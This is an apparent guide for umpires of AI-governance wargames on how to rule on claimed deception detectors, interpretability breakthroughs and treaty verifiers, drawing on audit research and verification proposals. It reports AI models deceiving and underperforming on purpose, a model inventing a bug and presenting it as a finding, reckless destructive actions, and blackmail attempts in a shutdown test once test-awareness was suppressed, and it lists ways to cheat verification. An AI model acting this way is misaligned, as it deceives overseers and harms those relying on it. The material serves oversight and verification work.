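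The lab's players can improve their odds by paying for a better test. If a test passes only 10% of unsound methods, a detector that passes has an 80% chance of working. To be 90% sure, the lab needs a test that passes no more than about 4.5% of them. Adding a second test as weak as the original raises the chance to 71%, but only if the two are independent. If both use the same lies told on instruction, a method that passed the first test for a bad reason will probably pass the second for the same reason.

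Outsiders may find the same pass less convincing. A rival lab that gave the method a 10% chance beforehand should now put it at 21%. A regulator who started at 30% but suspects that the lab ran three independent tests and published only a pass should end up at about 35%, because 78% of unsound methods would pass at least one of the three. The regulator doesn't know that the lab ran only one test. An umpire can let the lab address this suspicion by registering the test with the regulator before running it, so that a failure would also become known.

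The umpire should also write down what would expose the flaw, such as an outside evaluator testing the detector on unprompted lies, or the AI's player telling a lie that the detector should have caught. If dice set the AI's values, as in the game Adler played, the AI may have no reason to lie, and the lab could rely on a broken detector for the whole exercise without harm.

### Is a false success fair to players?

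Players can reasonably object that they made a sensible decision based on what the umpire told them, then lost because the umpire had misled them. They may also stop trusting the umpire's other statements, including those about the rules, which would slow down the rest of the exercise. But real labs have to act on tests that may be wrong, and an exercise in which every passed test is right would teach players that testing is conclusive.

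An umpire can report a test result without declaring that the technology works. For example, the umpire can truthfully say, "Your detector caught 94 of the 100 lies in your test set," and the players can ask what was in the test set. "Your detector works" would be a false statement about the game world, and players rely on the umpire alone for the truth about that world. The umpire should report what the characters would observe and never vouch for a false result. If a player asks the technical adviser how good the test is, the adviser should answer as honestly as the lab's own scientists could.

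It also helps to tell players at the start that any team's results may mislead them and that better tests are available in exchange for resources. Players then accept the risk before they know who it will affect. The hidden roll also protects the umpire. A team can fairly complain if the umpire chose its false success to add a twist to the story or because the team was too far ahead, but it can only complain about luck if the umpire set the odds first and let the dice decide. The umpire must then stick to the result, even if a working detector would make a better final round.

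A false success doesn't suit every exercise. A two-hour session for newcomers may not leave time for the flaw to come to light or for players to buy a second test. The players would then have no way to affect the outcome, so a detector with openly stated limits would teach them more. In an exercise that tests a response plan, a false success is useful only if the plan says how officials should check a lab's claims.

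#### Telling them afterwards

At the start of the debrief, before revealing anything, the umpire can ask every player to write down how likely they think it is that the detector worked. The umpire then reads out the 30% starting chance, the test's pass rates and the roll. If the lab's players wrote 90%, the gap between that and 50% is worth discussing whether or not the detector worked, because a lab that relied on it alone after one weak test took a 50% risk that it didn't.

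Telling the lab's players about the flaw privately during the break is kinder than letting them find out in front of their rivals. The umpire should explain to everyone what the lab heard, what it could have checked and which event would have exposed the flaw.

Umpires should also disclose false successes that never came to light during the exercise. Otherwise, someone may leave believing that a classifier trained on lies a model was instructed to tell solves the problem. If the lab abandoned a detector that worked after a bad test, umpires should disclose that too.

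Analysts need the record even more than the players do. A guide to adjudication on opanalytics.ca calls for diagnostic records that let analysts trace an apparent anomaly to its source. If a model passes its deception test in round two and deceives its developers in round four, the change looks like an umpire's mistake unless the notes contain the hidden roll. If the organiser plans to run the scenario again, the umpire can tell this group everything and make a new roll for the next group, so that former players can't give the answer away.

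## How should a claim to have solved interpretability be judged?

The umpire could rule on the deception detector because the lab's player had said what it catches, on which model and how often. A player who announces "we've solved interpretability" specifies none of this. Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and researchers count many things as progress in it, from finding one idea inside a model to showing that a whole system is safe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025), written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, sets out problems that were still unsolved. In a scenario set near the present, the player is claiming to have finished in a few months what much of the field then regarded as unfinished.

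### Four meanings of "solved"

As with any vague claim, the umpire can ask what the lab can now do that it couldn't before. There are four likely answers.

| What the lab can now do | Example | What it allows next |
|---|---|---|
| Find some concepts inside a model | Staff can point to the pattern that stands for "this is a test" | Watch or adjust that pattern, and choose better tests |
| Explain one behaviour | Staff know why the model falsified a log in March | Fix the cause and answer an official inquiry |
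| Detect one kind of fault reliably | A tool catches nine lies in ten, with few false alarms | Screen each new model and hold back those that fail |
| Certify that a fault is absent | The lab can show that the model doesn't lie to its operators | Give the model work that nobody checks, and ask a regulator to rely on the certificate |

Players easily slide from detecting a fault to certifying that it is absent. Suppose a tool finds all 20 of the faults that testers planted in a set of models. If the tool misses a share *m* of faults, its chance of finding all *n* planted ones is

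(1 − *m*)ⁿ

That chance is about 5% when *m* is 14% and *n* is 20, so a perfect score on 20 models can't rule out a tool that misses one fault in seven or eight. To show with the same confidence that the tool misses no more than 1% of faults, the lab would need a perfect score on about 300 planted faults. To show that it misses no more than 0.1%, the lab would need about 3,000. Even then, the result holds only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

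### How researchers look inside a model

As a model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Most interpretability methods turn activations into something a person can understand.

The lab's deception detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Training on labelled examples finds a weight *w* for each number *h* in the activation. To score a new answer, the probe computes

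score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

where *b* is a constant, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers a warning. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. But each probe measures only what its makers labelled. It may also pick up information that the model holds but doesn't use, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026.

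A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Here each *d* is a feature, each *a* is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) gives examples of features such as "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can also increase a feature's strength. When Anthropic did this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model's replies mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

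The features don't come with names, so a person or a model has to look at the text where a feature is most active and work out what the examples have in common (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The dictionary is also incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate the dictionary covers 3% at most, and rare concepts are more likely to be missing than common ones. Rebuilding is inexact too, and in the late 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that the error is going away.

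Circuit tracing follows how features lead to one another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a feature for "Dallas", which activates one for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers draw these steps as a diagram called an attribution graph. Each graph covers one prompt and inherits any errors in the features. When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. Researchers usually test a graph by switching off one part of the model and watching what changes, but other parts may compensate, which makes the result harder to interpret.

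#### Methods that produce words

Two methods from 2026 give the reader words instead of unnamed patterns. In the Jacobian lens, described in *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would shift the model's final layer, at that word and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix *J* per layer. For any activation *h*, they then compute

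word scores = *W* · norm(*J h*)

where *W* is the model's own table for turning its final layer into words, and "norm" rescales the numbers. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, sooner or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens takes little compute, since reading an activation requires one matrix multiplication per layer. But it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name (a token is a word or part of a word). It also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It may miss the model's routine, automatic processing entirely.

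*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes a model's activations in whole sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic counts a description as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

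An accurate rebuild doesn't prove that a description is faithful. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), a description can allow an accurate rebuild without reflecting what the model itself responds to. The descriptions also contain many false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced these by rewarding true statements in a short final phase of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

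Researchers train each describer for one model, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that training a new one for every modified copy would cost more than the audit itself. The original describer can still be of some use on a modified copy. In one test, three copies of a model had learned to hint at a secret word, and the original describer gave a different answer for each copy when all three read the same text.

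### What audits have found

An audit of models with planted faults is the closest thing an umpire has to a firing table for interpretability tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models wouldn't normally admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

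| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the half of the models that were hardest to get a confession from.

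Part of the trouble was that the agent didn't make good use of what its tools showed it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But they also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own.

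The average also hides large differences between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. A lab that audits the same model again with the same tools will tend to miss the same behaviours, so an umpire shouldn't treat a second audit as an independent roll with the same odds.

People have had mixed results too. In one earlier exercise, three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In another, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. After 160 person-hours with access to the models' activations, the team was right about one model and had wrongly accused all three that were not underperforming. With 80 more hours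 and permission to train the models, it was right about two, where tossing a coin would average 2.5. Five models are too few to give an error rate, but the false accusations matter for a game in which a lab might cancel a product because of an audit.

The Jacobian lens did better on two models with planted faults. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "trick" ranked high in the lens just as the model began to answer, while a clean version showed essentially none. The other model had a hidden aim of pleasing a biased grading system, and the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on unrelated prompts. But the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models and had clean versions for comparison. A lab that suspects an unknown fault in its newest model has to decide which words to worry about.

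#### Faults nobody planted

Labs now use these methods on real models before release. Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, among other methods, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one case, the model failed to find a bug it was asked to find, so it made one up and presented it as a discovery. The Jacobian lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" before its text contained any hint of deception.

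Bazzani and Mossing describe how researchers used written descriptions of activations during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card published with Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model knows these actions are transgressive as it takes them.

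These cases show that researchers can learn something about a real fault that the model's text doesn't contain. They don't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the same methods missed.

#### Testing an explanation by changing the cause

Anthropic's researchers also used the lens to test an explanation for why Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a well-known test. In the test, an AI assistant learns from emails that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens suggested that the model recognised the situation as artificial, so the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested then fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

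Recognising the test was therefore only part of the reason for the model's good behaviour, because the model still declined in 167 runs. An umpire can ask a lab for the same kind of evidence. If the lab has found the cause, removing it should change the behaviour. A fluent description of the model's thoughts is weaker evidence. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

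### Could a breakthrough come within a few rounds?

One argument for a sudden advance is that the methods have changed quickly. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers could identify millions of concepts inside a model and trace its steps, neither of which they could do a year earlier. Within 15 months, Anthropic had published two more methods that turn activations into words. The Jacobian lens is a fairly small change to an older technique, but the older technique showed neither "reward" nor "bias" when the researchers tried it on the same model. Another simple idea might bring a similar improvement.

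Researchers also have better targets than they used to. They can score a new tool overnight on a set of models with known faults, and AI agents have already done well at safety research that has a score to improve. A tool can be useful without complete understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives another example with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%. When researchers subtracted one pattern linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and it worked better than features from a sparse autoencoder.

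A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will pay off, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. If that is right, nobody's being able to describe a route to solving interpretability is weaker evidence against a claim to have solved it than it seems.

The case against accepting such a claim is that the people who tried hardest to understand models completely have mostly stopped expecting to. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that they are good for discovering unexpected things, but not good enough to justify the field's investment in them. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, and for the most part they didn't. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*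 (1 December 2025) explains why the team now works on narrower problems where it can measure success. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field "is probably dead".

Models are also becoming harder to explain. A model that works for hours, calls other software and reads its own earlier output can't be explained from one activation. Training the interpretability tools for longer doesn't reliably improve them. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests rose early in training, but some later fell even as the tools' descriptions allowed activations to be rebuilt more accurately.

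Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "solved". Nanda doubts that interpretability will give a deep and reliable understanding of a whole model. Amodei's long-run goal is a kind of brain scan with a "high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", which would detect many faults but could not show that a model has none. He would bet on a reliable version within five to ten years, although Anthropic's stated goal is to detect most model problems by 2027.

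Researchers still disagree about whether serious faults leave a mark that a simple tool can read. If they do, detection could improve suddenly even while most of the model remains unexplained, but it probably won't if the faults are spread across thousands of small steps. The planted faults studied so far can't settle this, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and readable part of it. An umpire can therefore treat a fast breakthrough in finding concepts or explaining an incident as ordinary progress, a fast breakthrough in detection as unlikely but possible, and a sudden general certificate as out of reach in a three-month round.

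### Four sample rulings

The probabilities below are judgements that assume a leading lab, a three-month round and a scenario set close to the present. In a scenario with much stronger AI researchers, an umpire could raise all of them except the one for the certificate, because it has no agreed score for those researchers to work towards.

#### "We have found the concepts inside our model"

If the claim is that staff can find and adjust concepts inside a model, the umpire can grant it without a dice roll, because labs already do this. The umpire should ask for a demonstration on new text, in which staff turn a concept such as "misleading the user" up or down and get the change in behaviour they predicted.

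The umpire might say: "You have a searchable catalogue of concepts for the current model. You don't know how much is missing, and some of the labels are wrong." The umpire could also add a side effect, such as publication of the catalogue helping rivals build stronger models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives real examples of interpretability findings being used this way, including new model designs that grew out of a discovery about how language models copy patterns. Two rounds later, staff might notice that the "misleading the user" concept is also active when the model summarises a crime novel, so some of their earlier warnings were false alarms.

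#### "We know why the model falsified the log"

A 60% chance is reasonable if the lab still has the model and the full record of the incident. The lab should write down its prediction first, then rerun the situation with the suspected cause removed. It should also rerun it with an unrelated change of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Suppose the model falsifies the log in 30% of reruns. If removing the suspected cause lowers that to 2% and the unrelated change leaves it at 30%, the umpire can grant the explanation in full.

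A fall to 12% would be a partial result. The lab would have found a real cause but not the only one, and its leaders would have to decide whether to tell the regulator that the matter is closed. If they did, the model could falsify another log in a setting where the known cause is missing.

#### "We can reliably detect deception"

A claim to have solved interpretability is a version of the earlier detector claim, and the 30% chance used there still seems fair. Before accepting that the lab has passed a test, the umpire should ask who chose the test cases. In a good test, an outside group prepares perhaps 40 models, plants the fault in some of them and doesn't tell the lab which. The lab must also beat investigators who can only chat with the models, since otherwise looking inside them has added nothing.

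The umpire could rule that the tool does everything the lab claimed, but only for the current model, and that refitting it to the next one takes six weeks' work. The lab can then screen its next model late or release it unscreened. The safety team might discover the error when it reviews an incident and finds that the tool had passed the model responsible.

#### "We can certify that our model has no such fault"

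The umpire should refuse a general claim to have solved interpretability without a dice roll, and tell the player why. To support the claim, the lab would need an exact definition of the fault, an account of every way the model could produce it, a known limit on the errors in that account, and an outside team that reached the same result, and no published work comes close to this for a large model.

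The lab can still make a limited claim. Suppose it runs the current version 3,000 times on the tasks it will do for a hospital, and people check every run without finding the fault. The lab can say with 95% confidence that the fault occurs in fewer than one run in a thousand on those tasks. That may satisfy the hospital's managers but not a rival government asked to rely on it in a treaty. If the hospital later connects the model to its ordering system, which the runs didn't cover, and the fault appears in the first week, the white cell can ask the lab's leaders whether they told the hospital that the claim applied only to the original tasks.

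## How should a claimed trusted verifier be judged?

A government that won't rely on a rival lab's certificate may want to check for itself, so a player might announce, "We've built a verifier that our rivals will trust." The umpire should first ask what the verifier checks, because players use the word for two different tools. An agreement verifier lets rivals confirm that each of them is keeping an AI treaty. An output checker confirms that an AI system or its output meets a written specification.

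Official documents also mix the two. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which defines AI verification as independently attesting to how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its safety tests were sound. A treaty inspector would care mostly about the training, while a hospital buying the system would care about the tests.

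An agreement verifier needs chips, buildings and inspectors and may take years to install, while an output checker can be a program that runs overnight. If the umpire doesn't ask which kind a team is claiming, the team can develop an output checker and then use it in treaty talks as if it were an agreement verifier.

### What an agreement verifier has to check

The umpire also needs to know which agreement the device is for. Suppose a treaty allows training runs above a certain amount of computing only under international oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty of this kind, with audits of the models, information security and management of any developer above the threshold. To know whether a rival is keeping it, a government has to answer four questions:

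1. How many AI chips does the rival have? Sales and shipping records give an estimate, and inspectors can count chips and compare serial numbers.
2. Where are the chips? Satellites can spot large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, but a small or disguised site is harder to find.
3. What are the chips doing? The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.
4. Did they do the work that the lab declared? A lab could report a small training run and carry out a large one.

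Finding out what the chips are doing is the hardest part. Enriching uranium leaves particles that nuclear inspectors can collect, but inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that separates permitted from prohibited computation (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each tool used by the UN's nuclear inspectors offers AI inspectors.

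*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the available methods into six layers, some on the chip, some off it and some reliant on people. The table describes five of these methods and a way to cheat each one.

| Method | How it works | How a lab might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Secure hardware signs a record of the code and data that a chip used | Tamper with the chip, or use chips without the hardware |
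| Network taps | A device watches the traffic between groups of chips, which is heavy and constant in a large training run | Split the run into parts that exchange little data |
| Partial re-execution | Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust and compare the results | Do the forbidden work on undeclared chips |
| Analog sensors | Instruments measure something physical, such as power use, to estimate how much computing took place | Pass off training as other heavy work |
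| Whistleblower programmes | Staff have a safe way to report violations | Tell only a few loyal people |

In partial re-execution, inspectors rerun a random sample of the work a lab has declared. If one in twenty pieces of that work is false, rerunning 60 will expose at least one about 95% of the time. Results can differ slightly between chips even when nobody cheats, so inspectors must also know how much difference to expect from honest work. Partial re-execution alone cannot detect chips that the lab never declared, however many pieces inspectors rerun.

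Using several layers of verification helps, but less than it would if the layers failed independently. Six independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together miss fewer than 2%, but a hidden data centre evades the certificates, the taps and the reruns all at once. An umpire should therefore ask which kind of cheating the team's device would catch, and expect it to miss others.

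The device also has to protect secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that shows one party that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. It adds that a scheme suitable for traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. If a player's verifier lets the rival read everything in the data centre, the lab's own government may be the first to object.

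### When could one be ready?

An umpire can roughly estimate how soon a verification method could start from the consent it needs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about advanced hardware. A government can order satellite pictures today, but it needs the rival's permission before it can send inspectors.

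Hardware verifiers take the longest to develop. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports an assessment that controls built into AI chips are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. It urges the government to bring in outside experts to speed up the work, so a player could reasonably spend a move on recruiting them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes such a system, with verification rules that the parties could update as technology changes. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it believes compliance with rules on AI development can be verified, but it is still asking governments to support the development of the tools.

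The Oxford report makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics so that its conclusions are more robust, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a summary by IAPS, whose staff contributed to the report. An umpire can do the same. The rulings below assume three-month rounds and a scenario set near the present. Only the ruling on secure hardware rests on a published estimate, "several years", which is read here as three; the others are judgements.

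| What the team claims | Whose consent it needs | A reasonable ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, intelligence and trade records | Nobody's | Ready this round |
| Inspectors who count chips at declared sites | The rival's | Ready one round after both teams agree terms |
| Network taps and power sensors at a few sites | The rival's | A trial after two to four rounds |
| Secure hardware on most AI chips | The chipmakers' and every party's | Ready after about 12 rounds, unless work began before the scenario |

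Most exercises end long before round 12. In Intelligence Rising, where each round covers two years, the same hardware could arrive in round 2.

Even if the design works, older chips don't have the device. Suppose a country owns a million AI chips without it and adds 250,000 with it each year. After three years, only 43% of its chips have the device, and the government could still cheat with the million older ones. The players could fit the device to old chips or destroy those chips, but each option costs money and needs its own agreement.

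### What a formal proof checks

An output checker looks easier to trust, particularly if it uses formal proof. The user writes a statement and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a small set of accepted rules, so the proof can come from an AI that nobody trusts. A rival can also run the check on its own computers, which is a great advantage in a treaty.

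However, the check covers only what the specification states. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain exactly the items in the input would close this loophole, but someone has to notice it first.

Specifications for AI systems are much harder to write. A lab might correctly prove that its agents can't send data over the network, yet an agent could still persuade an employee to carry a file out on a memory stick. Nobody can yet write "the model doesn't deceive people" as a formal statement, because that would require an exact definition of deception, as a general certificate would.

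An umpire can readily accept a player's claim to have an output checker for a short program, a mathematical result or the software in a measuring device. If a player claims to have proved that a model is honest, the umpire should ask for the exact statement that was proved, which will usually be about something narrower than honesty.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent mathematics releases show how far a machine-checked proof can be trusted, and the risk of error without one. In August 2026 the company published ten results, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on noze's company blog. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with formal versions in Lean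 and that more will follow. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A faithful translation into Lean would have failed at the wrong sign. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts, although *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

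Errors can spread further when new results depend on each other. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. Similarly, a team in an exercise may base its treaty proposal on a verifier that relies on an untested sensor from the previous round.

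Outsiders could quickly check only a little of this. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae, but he is concerned about the half or more that lack Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In the same report, Alex Townsend of Cornell says that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. If a lab presents 20 safety results at once, an umpire can apply Townsend's advice by ruling only on the ones that somebody else can check that round.

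#### Checked, but is it the same proof?

A Lean proof leaves a different doubt, about whether the formal version means the same thing as the paper's version. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how a mismatch can arise. They start with the claim that, for every *x* of −1 or more,

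*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0

The claim is true, but the written proof is faulty. It factorises the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it found the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone told only that "the proof passes in Lean" would conclude that the written argument was sound.

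Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function (a derivative measures how fast something changes), but the closest Lean version needs five, so it proves something weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

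Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate ordinary mathematical writing faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any computational problem. This is a worst-case result, and a person can still check a particular statement if it's short. The Lean statement of OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging in that statement.

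When a team claims to have an output checker, the umpire can ask how long the statement is and who outside the team has read it. A nine-line statement that a rival's mathematicians have read deserves more trust than a thousand-page one that only the lab's AI has read.

Checking may take little time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution. An umpire who has granted a lab an AI that capable shouldn't require it to spend a whole round on a formal proof. Getting outsiders to agree that the proof addresses the right claim will take longer.

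### Why trust isn't part of the device

The player also claimed that rivals will trust the verifier. No technical adviser can confirm that, because it depends on what the rivals already suspect. Amodo argues that verification technologies would let the US and China slow AI development "without having to naively trust one another". Each side could rely less on the other's promises, but would still have to trust the device, and probably the people who built it.

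Suppose a rival initially thinks there is an even chance that a lab is complying. The lab's device reports compliance for 99% of labs that comply and catches 95% of labs that cheat. If the rival accepts those figures, a report of compliance raises its confidence that the lab is complying to about 95%.

Now suppose the rival suspects there is a 30% chance that a lab planning to cheat would have secretly rigged the device to give clean readings. A cheating lab would then get a clean reading 33.5% of the time, because rigged devices always give one and unrigged devices miss 5% of cheating. The same reading raises the rival's confidence to only 75%.

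| What changes | Rival's confidence after a clean reading |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the device catches 95% of cheats, and the rival suspects rigging at 30% | 75% |
| Better sensors catch 99.9% of cheats | 77% |
| The rival's engineers take devices apart, and suspicion falls to 5% | 91% |

Nearly perfect sensors add two percentage points to a government's confidence that the other side will comply, and inspection adds 16. A government that considers a secretly broken treaty five times as bad as a kept treaty is good should sign only if it is more than 83% sure the other side will comply. Inspection would raise its confidence above that threshold, but better sensors would not.

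Researchers who design these devices take a similar view. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls for open-source hardware that protects privacy, because there may be no organisation that every party would trust to inspect its AI programme closely. With an open design, each party can check the hardware for itself.

Mathematicians have reacted to secrecy much as a rival government might. In October 2026, OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of physics, is mathematically sound. According to Hindustan Times, it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so the claim remains in question for everyone else. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland said he would treat OpenAI's claims about single agents solving problems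 in one attempt as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. Sutherland isn't an enemy of OpenAI, so a rival state would have more reason to insist on replication.

### Giving the rival's players a say

Since the rival changes its mind by inspecting the device, its players should take part in the ruling. The umpire still decides what is true of the device in the game, while the rival's players decide what their government would need to see and whether it is satisfied.

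The umpire can do this in four steps, which take about five minutes:

1. The building team says what it will show, such as the design files, a few sample devices or a visit to the factory.
2. The rival team writes down what would convince it, before it sees any result.
3. The two teams negotiate the difference. The umpire rules on whether a demand is technically possible and what it would reveal.
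4. The umpire tells the rival team what its engineers found, and the players decide whether to accept the device.

The umpire controls what the engineers find, so a player can't invent a defect. If the device is sound and the lab allows a proper inspection, the engineers report no fault. If it's flawed, the umpire rolls to see whether they notice the flaw.

Writing down a rival's conditions for accepting the verifier early makes it harder for the rival to keep asking for more. For example, the rival asks to choose 30 devices at random from the production line and take them apart. The lab agrees, and the engineers find nothing wrong. The rival can still reject the verifier, but everyone in the room will see that it has changed its terms.

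#### Doesn't this give the rival a veto?

A lab's player could fairly complain that their team built a good device and a rival made it worthless by refusing to accept it. If the rival is ahead in the race, or the exercise rewards the first team to reach AGI, it may refuse any verifier because it doesn't want the treaty.

The rival can refuse to sign a treaty, as real governments can. If an umpire forced the rival to believe the verifier works, players would learn that good engineering is enough to produce a treaty. Even if the rival refuses, the lab's own regulator can install the verifier, allied countries can sign an agreement that relies on it, and a later government on the rival's side may change its mind.

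The umpire can also put pressure on a rival that refuses to sign. If the rival's engineers found no fault in the device, the white cell can have neutral countries publicly ask why the rival won't sign, or have the rival's own scientists leak their report. This gives the rival's players a reason to explain themselves, and their explanation may show that they never objected to the device. If they are afraid that inspectors would see something else in their data centres, the teams can negotiate about that.

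A veto is a bad idea in some exercises. If the organisers want to study how governments behave under a treaty that already works, they should announce before play that everyone accepts the verifier. If nobody plays the rival, the white cell should write down its conditions in advance, so that it can't base its ruling on the ending it prefers.

### Two sample rulings

#### The device works, but the rival doesn't believe it

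A lab and its government build a network tap that can distinguish a large training run from other work. The umpire has determined by a secret roll that the device works. The lab demonstrates it at one data centre but won't release the design, because that would reveal how the lab's chips communicate.

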